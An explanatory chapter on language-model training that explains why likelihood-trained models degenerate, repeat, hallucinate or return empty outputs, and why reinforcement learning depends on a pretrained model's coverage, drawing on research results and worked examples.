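The argument is sound but less alarming for language models than it looks, because nearly all of the 4.6 nats fall on the first token. Suppose $p$ has a loss of 2 nats per token on human text, while $q$ assigns equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens and has a loss of 10.8. Each human token multiplies the odds in favour of $p$ by about 6,600, so a single token moves them from 99 to 1 against $p$ to about 67 to 1 in its favour. Given the opening of a letter, the model would continue it sensibly, and it would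 produce gibberish only when starting from nothing. Theis and colleagues, who wrote mainly about images, make the same point about filling in missing pixels.

A stronger version of the argument uses a model that is perfect except that it draws 1% of its tokens at random. This raises its loss on human text by about 0.01 nats per token, a sixth of the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. But a 1,000-token letter from this model would contain about ten random tokens, and only one letter in 23,000 would contain none. A prompt doesn't help, because the fault can recur at every token.

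The log score heavily penalizes low probabilities for human text, so likelihood training tends to err by spreading probability too widely. Theis and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a single bell curve to data that fall into separate clusters. The curve with the highest likelihood covers all the clusters and the empty space between them, whereas two other criteria produced curves that covered one cluster well and left out the rest. A language model that can't match its corpus exactly faces a similar trade-off between covering all the human text and giving little probability to text people wouldn't write.

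Good samples don't guarantee a good likelihood either. A program that reprints stored letters from its training data produces perfect letters but gives any new letter a probability of zero. Either measure can therefore be good while the other is poor, though they usually improve together among similar models trained in the same way. Theis and colleagues mention one study of small image patches in which people more often mistook samples for real ones when they came from models with higher likelihoods. The link looks weaker at the highest likelihoods. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that image models with better likelihoods often have slightly worse scores for visual realism. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) cites the mixture argument as a reason to judge a model's samples one at a time, but doing that automatically for text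 would require the scorer that natural language lacks.

### When the most probable output is nothing

One way to avoid the odd words that sampling sometimes picks is to search for the most probable text instead. Translation systems did this for years with beam search. The program keeps, say, the ten most probable unfinished translations, extends each with every possible next token, keeps the ten most probable results, and repeats until it has a finished sentence. It can miss the most probable translation if that one starts with an unlikely word and is dropped early.

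Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, described a search that is guaranteed to find a model's most probable translation. Adding a token can only lower a text's probability, so a program can discard any unfinished translation that is already less probable than the best finished one. They used this search with a model that translates English into German, on 2,169 sentences.

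| Search method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the most probable output | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search with ten candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. With a larger and better model, this was still true for 25.8% of them. The beam search had worked only because it failed to find the most probable translation.

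If a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.6, the whole translation's probability is about 0.00004. An empty output with a probability of 0.0001 is more likely, although the model would produce it only once in 10,000 samples. The problem is worst for long sentences, and the most probable output was empty for almost all of those above 40 tokens. Length explains much of the damage. On the 48% of the test set where a slower search was feasible, Stahlberg and Byrne searched for the most probable translation with as many tokens as the human one. These translations had a BLEU score of 37.9, compared with 37.0 for beam search.

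In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) disputed the conclusion that the model had a serious defect, and instead blamed the search for its most probable output. They found that a translation model's samples match human translations well in various statistics, but that its single most probable output has so little probability that it is close to arbitrary. On this view, likelihood training had worked, and people were using the resulting model badly.

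Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, strengthened this reply by showing that even a perfect model's most probable output can be worthless. Suppose a scientific paper could have $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples contain one of ten equally common bad outputs instead, such as an empty page. Each bad output then has a probability of $\varepsilon/10$, and each good abstract has a probability of about $1/2^{100}$. The bad outputs are the most probable unless $\varepsilon$ is below roughly $8 \times 10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion were bad, a perfect model would rank a bad output first, but sampling from it would produce one only about once in a trillion samples. If there were only 20 good answers, as there might be when translating a three-word sentence, each would remain more probable than any bad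 output until a third of the data was bad.

Their experiments fit this account. For LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, the most probable answer was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. Most of the exceptions were requests for a single fact, which have few plausible answers. For two versions of the model that developers had tuned on complete answers, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. As with the condolence note, having more good ways to write something leaves less probability for each, so a stock failure such as an empty answer can more easily be the most probable output.

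### Typical text

Coin tosses show the same effect. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, use a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ sequences have 60 heads and 40 tails, and their combined probability is 8%, whereas 100 heads in a row will practically never happen.

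Information theory describes what does happen with the typical set. For sequences of length $T$ from a source with an entropy of $H$ per symbol, it contains every sequence $y$ for which

$$\left| \frac{-\log p(y)}{T} - H \right| < \varepsilon$$

A typical sequence has an average loss close to the entropy. For the coin, $H$ is 0.67 nats per toss, and a run of 100 heads has an average loss of only 0.51, so it is too predictable to be typical. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) gives the formal result that, for such a coin, the typical set contains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the total probability once the sequences are long enough, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

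Likelihood training moves a model's whole distribution towards that of human writing. A typical sample from the model then resembles a typical piece of human writing, but nothing in the training makes the model's single most likely text resemble one.

### Loops, tails and sampling methods

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) documents a further problem with open-ended writing, using GPT-2. For each method of choosing words, a version with 762 million parameters wrote 5,000 continuations of web page openings, each up to 200 tokens long. Asked to continue a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the model under beam search named the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México and then repeated the name until it ran out of space. When it sampled freely from its probabilities, it produced a paragraph about Bolivian cattle who say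 "Lunch, marge."

| Method | Perplexity of the text | Texts that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Most probable token at each step | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search with 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Unrestricted sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus sampling, $p = 0.95$ | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The loops occur because each time a phrase appears, the model gives it a higher probability of appearing again, so a method that always takes the most probable token keeps repeating it. The cattle come from the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability. Their combined probability is high enough that the model often picks one, much like the imaginary model with 1% random tokens. One strange word then makes the next few harder to predict sensibly.

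At each step, nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and samples from that group in proportion to their probabilities. If "very", "not" and "so" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $p = 0.9$, it keeps "very" and "not" and raises their probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33. The size of the group depends on the context. After "for your", hundreds of words may be reasonable, but after "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de", practically only one is. Always keeping the 40 most likely tokens would exclude many reasonable words in the first case and allow unreasonable ones in the second.

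Holtzman and colleagues also measured how well a classifier could tell each method's texts from human ones, using the model's probabilities and ratings by 20 people for each of 200 texts. On a scale where 1 means that the classifier can't tell them apart, nucleus sampling scored 0.97 and unrestricted sampling 0.67. Nucleus sampling improves the text by giving most tokens a probability of exactly zero, but this makes its log score infinitely bad on any human text that contains one of those tokens. In the small example, it can never write "I am so sorry". To get a usable figure for nucleus sampling, the researchers had to blend some of the original distribution back in.

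Holtzman and colleagues suggested that people don't write the most probable text because speakers avoid stating the obvious, and they doubted that larger models trained in the same way would fix the mismatch. The suggestion is plausible, but the coin's typical sequences aren't the most probable ones either, so most of the effect can be explained without appealing to how people converse. Meister and colleagues built a sampling method on typicality. It favours tokens whose loss is close to the entropy of the model's prediction at that point. In the three-word example the entropy is 0.90 nats, and "not", with a loss of 1.20, is closer to it than "very", with 0.51. On summaries and stories, the method's output was about as good as nucleus sampling's and less repetitive.

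### Errors that lead to more errors

Exposure bias, a model's lack of practice with its own mistakes, could do the most damage in long texts. Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ tokens. If a mistake spoils only itself, the expected number of bad tokens is $\varepsilon H$. If the first mistake takes the model into unfamiliar text where it never gets anything right again, the expected number is roughly

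$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon\,(H - t + 1) \approx \frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}$$

If a model makes one mistake per 10,000 tokens, a 1,000-token text will contain an average of 0.1 bad tokens. If each mistake also makes every later token bad, the average rises to about 50. Robotics researchers have seen the same problem in cars that learn by imitating drivers. A small steering error puts the car at the edge of the road, where none of the recorded drivers had been.

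*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, the classic remedy for compounding errors. The learner acts, an expert marks what he would have done in each situation that arises, and the learner trains on those corrections. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to the length of the sequence. For text, a person would have to supply the right next word for every clumsy half-sentence the model writes, so the method gives up the main advantage of pretraining, which is that it learns from text people have already written.

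Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation can often do without this help if it uses the log loss. Let $J(\pi^\star)$ be the average score of the expert's texts and $J(\hat\pi)$ that of the imitator's, where the score is for a whole text and lies between 0 and $R$. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

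$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded texts and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different models that training could produce. The length $H$ does not appear.

The proof uses the fact that the imitator and the expert have written the same text until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere is therefore the same whether one follows the expert's text, as in training, or the imitator's own, as in use. Whatever happens after they disagree can lower the imitator's score by at most $R$. The log loss, unlike a count of wrong tokens, measures how well the imitator matches whole texts.

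The result depends on several conditions, most of which human writing doesn't clearly meet. The imitator must use the same parameters at every position, which language models do. The score must have a fixed range. If every token can earn a point, the guarantee depends on length again. People also don't always write the same thing in the same situation. With experts who vary in this way, the bound on the shortfall still doesn't depend on length, but in general it shrinks only with the square root of the number of texts, $n$, so halving it takes about four times as many texts. The most doubtful condition is that one of the possible models matches the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues met this condition in their experiments by using the same kind of network for the expert and the imitator. Imitators that walked a simulated figure or played an Atari game did no worse over longer runs. In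 the one language-like task, closing a series of brackets in the right order, the imitator fell further behind the expert as the sequences grew, which they attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert.

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when no available model exactly matches human writing. Even if some model is within a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$, next-token training can produce one whose squared distance is around $\varepsilon^2 H$, where $H$ is the number of tokens in the text. Over 1,000 tokens, a squared distance of 0.0001 can become about 0.1. They prove that no loss that adds up separate scores for each token can avoid this growth in the worst case. A method that compares whole texts could avoid it, but the known one takes too much computation to run.

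So exposure bias is a real effect of imperfect models, and better models should suffer less from it. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) report in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that accumulated errors lower the quality of generated text, and that perplexity fails to show it. This is expected, since perplexity on a corpus measures how well a model predicts the next word after human text, not after its own output. The broader claim that long answers from such models must go wrong assumes that a model can never recover from an error. People correct their mistakes in writing, as in "sorry, I meant Tuesday", and a model that has learned from their text can do the same.

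### Falsehoods

A model that matched its corpus perfectly would also reproduce the corpus's faults. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a corpus of 100-word stories, excellent except that each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. A perfect model's samples would average ten mistakes, and about one in 38,000 would have none. (The paper gives this chance as $10^{-100}$, which is the chance that every word is wrong.) In this example, the most probable text is better than a typical sample, because the correct spelling of each word is more likely than any misspelling.

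That works only when errors are scattered. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) collected 817 questions that many people get wrong because of shared misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, although they did better on similar trivia questions without a popular wrong answer. This makes sense if the larger models had learned more exactly what people tend to write. The figures are dated. They describe models from 2021, most of which had not been tuned to answer questions, and Lin and colleagues had used one of those models, GPT-3, to help select hard questions. But a lower loss still means a closer match to what people write, whether or not it is true.

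A language model trained on a corpus with no false statements would still produce some. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, using birthdays as an example. A person's birthday can't be predicted from other facts about them, so a model can learn it only by reading it. If 20% of the birthday facts in the corpus appear exactly once, the researchers expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

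The Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical rule, uses the share of observations that have occurred only once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear only once, about a fifth of the birthdays in fresh text will belong to people whose birthdays were not in the corpus. The best possible prediction for these people spreads its probability evenly across all 365 days, with a loss of 5.9 nats. A date sampled from that prediction is wrong 364 times out of 365, but it reads just like a date the model has learned.

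The model could write "I don't know her birthday" instead of guessing a date. But people who begin a sentence with "Her birthday is" nearly always finish it with a date, so a model that stopped to express doubt would assign a lower likelihood to what they write. The model's probabilities reflect its uncertainty, which is lost when it picks one date. Kalai and colleagues also prove a more general bound, based on how well a model's probabilities separate valid statements from plausible errors in an even mixture of the two. Apart from some correction terms, a base model's rate of false output is at least twice its error rate at this sorting.

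The bound applies to models that match the corpus frequencies, and a developer can avoid it by training the model to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers often don't, because benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. They suggest stating a penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

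### Whether imitation limits ability

A model that learns to imitate people, mistakes included, can sometimes outperform them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess, where ratings make ability easy to measure. They trained three networks to predict the moves in online games by players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500, respectively. With the temperature set close to zero, so that each network nearly always chose its most probable move, the first two reached a rating of about 1,500. The third did not surpass the players it learned from.

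The likely reason is that weak players make different mistakes. Suppose 60% of them find the right move in some position and the rest choose among a dozen bad ones. A network that samples from its prediction is right 60% of the time, like the players, but one that takes the most probable move is always right. It acts as a majority vote of players who faced similar positions. It therefore fails where most players make the same mistake, and it gains little when their mistakes are too alike, which is how Zhang and colleagues explain the third network's result.

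The most common choice is often the best one in chess, but in a condolence letter it is often a cliché. A majority vote over thousands of letters would remove spelling mistakes and tactless remarks, but it would also remove personal details that make a letter better, such as how the dead man used to hum while he did the accounts.

A model can exceed individual writers in other ways. It learns from a whole web corpus, which covers more subjects than any one person knows. Predicting a text can also take more ability than writing it did, as in Arbital's example of the line that states the factors of a number. Learning by imitation therefore doesn't limit a model to the abilities of the writers it imitates. But the objective rewards matching the particular writer, so a base model that could solve a problem correctly should still give a wrong solution when the text so far looks like the work of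 someone who would get it wrong.

### Every token counts the same

The pretraining loss is an unweighted sum over tokens. Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "Give the child 5 ml of the syrup." One model splits its probability evenly between "5" and "50" and predicts everything else with certainty. Another splits its probability evenly between "syrup" and "medicine" and predicts everything else, including the dose, with certainty. Both have a loss of 0.69 nats on this sentence, even though half of the first model's instructions would be dangerous and none of the second model's would be.

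Treating doses and synonyms equally does less damage over a whole training run than it seems to. Training should eventually remove much of the loss on doses, because a careful reader can often work out the dose from the rest of the leaflet. The loss on synonyms will remain, because no amount of learning will reveal which one a writer happened to prefer. But real models stop training with some loss remaining, and where it remains depends on how often each kind of token occurs and how hard it is to predict, not on how much an error would matter. A developer could give doses more weight, but someone would then have to judge which of trillions of tokens matter most, and pretraining avoids that kind of judgement about the text.

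### What better sampling, more data and other objectives can repair

Sampling methods deal well with loops, empty outputs and odd low-probability words, because a good text is already among the model's likely samples. They also reduce mistakes that are individually rare. They can't supply a birthday that the model never read, or change how common a myth is in the text it learned from.

Training larger models on more data makes them match their corpus more closely, which should reduce tail noise and the build-up of errors. It helps with rare facts only as far as the added text repeats them, and new web pages also mention people who appear on no other page.

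For some faults, the remedy is less obvious. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways to stop GPT-2 from writing insults. With nucleus sampling, the original model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 52.0% of a set of harmless prompts. An existing method, which continues likelihood training on selected non-toxic text, reduced this to 36.0%. Quark, which tunes the model on a reward for low toxicity, reduced it to 3.5%. However, the same toxicity detector supplied Quark's reward and measured the result, so these figures may overstate the benefit of changing the objective. When people compared the two methods' texts on these prompts, they picked each as less toxic 12% of the time. On story prompts, they favoured Quark by 16% to 10%.

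Lu and colleagues also report a case where a model wrote better despite assigning a lower likelihood to human text. They compared small GPT-2 models that always took the most probable next token. Unlikelihood training, an older method that adds a repetition penalty to the usual loss, raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 24.23 to 28.57 and the overall human rating of the model's output from 1.96 to 3.00. Nucleus sampling nearly eliminates repetition without any change to training.

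The case for a different objective is stronger where a model that matched its corpus perfectly would still be wrong. Such a model would state a date where it should admit ignorance, because writers state one there. It would also repeat a false belief that most writers share, and take no more care over a dose than over a synonym. A better corpus can help with the first two problems, if somebody can identify the texts in which people admit ignorance or correct the false belief. Fixing any of the three requires training on information about what a reader wants from the text, which the frequencies in a corpus supply only by accident.

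## Why training by reward needs a pretrained model to start from

A reward could supply information about readers' wishes that a corpus leaves out. But training an untrained network by RL alone would almost certainly fail, even with a program that could score the quality of any text perfectly, because the network would never produce anything that deserved a good score.

### Random text

An untrained network gives every token roughly the same probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens. Suppose $10^{30}$ of them are good short condolence notes. That is a very generous estimate, since Dreyer and Marcu's annotators found 850 billion translations for a typical Chinese sentence. The network's chance of writing a good note is then 1 in $10^{64}$. DeepSeek's main RL experiment scored about 5.3 million answers, so a run of that length would practically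 never produce a good note.

Even a perfect scorer that could give partial credit would give almost all random strings the same score, because they are equally useless as condolence notes. In DeepSeek's method, a group of answers with equal rewards does not change the model. A scorer that measured how close a useless string was to becoming a good note would help, but that is different from measuring how good the note is. Ranzato and colleagues had this problem with a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, which is why MIXER started from a model already trained to maximize likelihood.

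AlphaZero could start from random play because nearly every game of Go has a winner, so two random players produce wins to learn from straight away. Each player chooses among at most a few hundred legal moves and faces an opponent as weak as itself, whereas a program that writes random tokens has no such opponent to beat.

Pretraining makes a fitting continuation far more likely. The model in the earlier example would continue "I" with "am so sorry for your loss" once in 500 attempts, compared with once in $1.6 \times 10^{28}$ for a network that gave all 50,000 tokens equal probability.

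### One number per answer

Pretraining can start from a randomly initialized network because a text of 1,000 tokens provides about 1,000 prediction targets, regardless of what the network would have written. Training by reward provides only one number for an answer of the same length that is marked right or wrong.

One can measure the difference in bits. If a model is right with probability $s$, learning whether an answer was right provides on average

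$$-s\log_2 s-(1-s)\log_2(1-s)$$

bits. This is at most 1, when the model is right half the time. It is 0.81 for a model that is right a quarter of the time, and 0.01 for one that is right once in a thousand attempts. A human text on which the model has a loss of 2 nats per token provides about 2.9 bits per token, or 2,900 bits over 1,000 tokens.

This comparison exaggerates the advantage of prediction. Many of the 2,900 bits record choices that hardly matter, such as "syrup" or "medicine". The reward's single bit is about exactly what the developer wants, and it applies to the model's own answer, including mistakes that no writer in the corpus made. RL also uses more than that bit. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a guess-and-check procedure, in which the model trains on its own guesses and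 the loss weights each guess by its reward. A right answer therefore supplies a target at every token, as a page from the corpus does. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so they can't introduce a step that it would never have produced.

In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to find the parity of 50 bits, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. Some training examples gave only the answer, and others gave the running parity after each bit and then the answer. Neural networks learn these steps easily, but learning to give the answer directly is notoriously hard for them. When a quarter of the examples included the steps, a network that always chose its most probable token still did no better than guessing after training on 50,000 batches of 256 examples. It gave only the answer because most examples did. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers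 then raised its accuracy to 100% almost immediately.

The network learns quickly to write out the steps because each round of training doubles the odds that it will use this better method. After pretraining, it wrote out the steps in a quarter of its samples and got all of those right. It guessed in the other three quarters, and half of the guesses were right. The steps therefore appeared in $0.25/0.625$, or 40%, of its right answers. If the network now trains only on its right answers, it will write out the steps 40% of the time, then 57%, then 73%. Twenty doublings would raise odds of one in a million to about even, but only if the better method appeared in the initial samples.

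### Coverage

The probability of good answers before RL starts therefore matters a great deal. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study it under the name of coverage. Let $q$ again be the distribution of human text and $p$ the model's distribution, with $x$ a prompt and $y$ an answer. They define

$$\text{Cov}_N(q \,\|\, p) = \Pr_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

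This is the share of human answers that are at least $N$ times less probable under the model than among people. A low value is good, despite the name. A value of 0.05 means the model covers 95% of human answers.

$N$ is the number of answers a developer can sample. In best-of-$N$ sampling, the model writes $N$ answers and a scorer picks the best one. Suppose that, for a single question, $q$ contains only right answers and $\text{Cov}_N$ is 0.1. The covered answers then make up 0.9 of $q$, and the model gives each of them more than $1/N$ of its probability in $q$. The model therefore gives them a total probability of more than $0.9/N$. A sample of $5N$ answers will contain at least 4.5 right ones on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 1% at most. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ to succeed.

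Not all human answers are right. If a tenth of them are, and $\text{Cov}_{N/10}$ is 0.005, best-of-$N$ will fail about 5% of the time. That rate is ten times 0.005 because, in the worst case, all the uncovered answers are right ones, and 0.5% of all answers is 5% of the right ones.

Coverage is related to the training loss. The KL divergence is the average of $\log (q/p)$ over human answers, while $\text{Cov}_N$ is the share of answers for which $\log (q/p)$ is at least $\log N$. For any $N$ above $e$, the first limits the second:

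$$\text{Cov}_N \le \frac{\text{KL}}{\log (N/e)}$$

Each uncovered answer has a log ratio of at least $\log N$, so together they add at least $\text{Cov}_N \log N$ to the average. Covered answers can have a negative log ratio, where the model gives them more probability than people do, but together they lower the average by at most $\text{Cov}_N$. So KL is at least $\text{Cov}_N(\log N - 1)$, which is the same statement.

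This limit is useful for short answers. If the KL divergence is 0.01 nats per token, a 20-token answer has a divergence of 0.2 nats, and at most 3.4% of answers are uncovered at $N = 1{,}000$. For a 1,000-token answer, the divergence is 10 nats and the limit is 170%, which is uninformative because the share can't exceed 100% anyway. Lowering the limit to 10% would take about $10^{44}$ samples.

The KL divergence grows with length because it adds up the errors at every token, but coverage counts an answer only once, however badly the model does on it. Suppose a model is perfect except on 1% of prompts, which are in a language it has hardly learned, and there it loses 1 nat per token. At 1,000 tokens, the KL divergence is 10 nats, as in the last example, yet only 1% of answers are uncovered. At 10,000 tokens it is 100 nats, and still only 1% are uncovered. (A model with a small error on every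 token of every answer would lose coverage as answers got longer, so this doesn't happen automatically.)

Training on likelihood favours good coverage. Each uncovered answer in the training data lowers the model's log-likelihood by at least $\log N$ nats relative to the true distribution, so a model with many uncovered answers has a noticeably worse likelihood than the best one available. Chen and colleagues use this to prove guarantees that, for some families of models, barely depend on length. They assume that one of the possible models matches the data exactly, which is also the most doubtful condition in Foster and colleagues' work on imitation. Chen and colleagues also show that ordinary step-by-step training can produce a model with worse coverage on long texts than the highest-likelihood model, though rescaling the steps removes this problem in the simplified models they analyse.

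The experiments used a graph-reasoning task. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to answer length, while coverage stayed about the same. During training, however, coverage sometimes worsened while the KL divergence kept improving, and the saved model with the lowest loss was then not the one most likely to solve a problem in $N$ attempts. To see how this can happen, suppose each question has one right answer, which people always give.

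| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.05 on every question | 1 on 90% of questions, 0.000045 on the rest |
| Average loss per answer | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| $\text{Cov}_{100}$ | 0 | 10% |
| Questions solved in one attempt | 5% | 90% |
| Questions solved at least once in 100 attempts | 99% | 90% |

Researchers call the last two rows pass@1 and pass@100. The later model is far better for someone who asks only once. The earlier one is arguably a better start for RL, because it would earn a reward some of the time on every question, while the later one would almost never earn any on a tenth of them. Chen and colleagues prove their results for best-of-$N$ sampling and acknowledge that the role of coverage in RL itself is less well understood.

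### Starting probability and the form of the reward

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded four open models from the Qwen family only when the output contained an exact 14-word film quotation about a box of chocolates, with a deduction for extra words. They also made a version of each model that was more likely to produce the line, by training it on film quotations, a fifth of which were the target.

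| Model | Unmodified, before and after RL | Probability raised first, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |

A third version of each model, which they trained to avoid the line, started at 0.00% and stayed there.

The starting probabilities in the middle column belong to different models, so on their own they might reflect size or training history. But the largest model learned nothing, and every model learned the line once its probability was high enough. In a group of 16 answers, a model that succeeds 3.52% of the time has a 44% chance of at least one success. At 0.48% the chance is 7%. Even Qwen2-7B needed about 40 training steps before its reward began to climb. (The figure of 0.00% comes from 10,000 samples,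 so the true probability may be slightly above zero.)

Clay and colleagues then replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the target. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%, while the largest model stayed at zero. But the target has 68 characters, so an output with one wrong letter already scores about 0.985, and correcting that letter raises the reward only slightly. The version of Qwen3-1.7B with the raised probability ended up producing the exact line less often under this reward than under the all-or-nothing one.

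Their second task was a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy

$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$$

The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, but both counts include $(0,0)$, so the answer is 117. Under the sparse reward, the model earned 1 for answering 117 and 0 for any other answer. Under the stepwise reward, another language model checked for five milestones, such as setting up the factors, respecting the limits on $x$ and $y$, and removing the duplicate pair. Later milestones earned more, and an answer of 118, which counts $(0,0)$ twice, earned 0.6.

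| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before RL | Sparse reward | Stepwise reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained on the solution first | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Trained to avoid the solution | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The two runs in the first row differ only in their reward, so the 10.2% result was limited by the sparse reward, not by what the model could learn. The model could already carry out parts of the solution, and the stepwise reward gave it credit for those parts before it could complete the whole solution. Some of its successful solutions also took a different route from the one in the training example.

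Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour with "vanishing support" in the base model. That seems too strong. A rate of 3.92% is five right answers in 128, and where the starting rate was zero, partial credit didn't produce any right answers either. The model trained to avoid the solution reached an average reward of about 0.6, which it could earn by answering 118 every time. The experiment also trained and tested on the same single problem, so its results are evidence about finding one solution, not about mathematical ability in general.

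Whoever wrote the milestones had to know the solution. A stepwise reward makes up for a weak starting model by putting more knowledge into the scorer. Nobody has a list of intermediate steps that reliably lead to a good condolence note, so the model has to start out writing notes that are already fairly close to good.

The starting model matters even when the reward carries no information. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 maths prompts, and its maths scores rose. When they used 10,000 varied prompts instead, its score barely changed on one maths benchmark and fell on another. A different model, OLMo 3, fell from 86% to about 32% on school maths after training with random rewards on 100 maths prompts. As with the constant rewards that Choshen and colleagues tried in translation, training on a few prompts makes a model give its usual answers more often,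 which helps if those answers are mostly right.

### How much pretraining is enough

RL can work after surprisingly little pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early it starts to work. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and applied RL to each copy, rewarding correct final answers. After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone, with no training on worked solutions, did as well as the usual sequence of imitating worked solutions and then applying RL.

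The 18% comes from runs that succeeded. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed, depending on the random seed. In one failed run, the model learned the answer format but little of the mathematics, and its reward on held-out questions settled at 10%, all from a small bonus for laying out the answer correctly.

RL was less effective on MATH, a set of competition problems, where it stayed behind the usual sequence at every stage of pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, which started with better scores but gained no more from RL than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the small model's pretraining increased the gain substantially. This would be expected if coverage is the bottleneck, because the added text makes correct solutions more probable. However, a fifth of their original corpus was already mathematics,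 so 4 billion tokens of ordinary web text might not have been enough. Sampling 64 answers per question during RL instead of 5 made little difference to the final scores.

R1-Zero, the DeepSeek model that skipped supervised fine-tuning, started from a base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It therefore doesn't prove that RL can produce reasoning by itself, as is sometimes claimed. During RL, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer and included more checking and backtracking. At 15.6%, a group of 16 answers contains 2.5 correct ones on average, so there was plenty to reward from the first step. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the base model's corpus held a substantial amount of mathematics and code, including step-by-step reasoning, and some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* credits this exposure with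 enabling the base model to generate plausible solutions for RL to select from.

### Whether RL only sharpens a base model

If RL selects from what a base model can already write, it may add nothing new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with RL-trained versions on maths, code and problems with pictures. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL version when both had 128 attempts. The researchers also did a training run of their own, in which the single-attempt success rate rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

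The invented table above has the same pattern, which researchers call sharpening. RL makes a model put nearly all its probability on one answer for many problems, but hardly ever find the answer to some others.

To check whether the base models were just guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 such school problems that the base model had solved, at least one solution was valid. The pattern was the same for code, where guessing is hardly possible because a program must pass every test. Yue and colleagues also found that the RL model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, meaning that the base model could well have written them, but this analysis covered only two problems.

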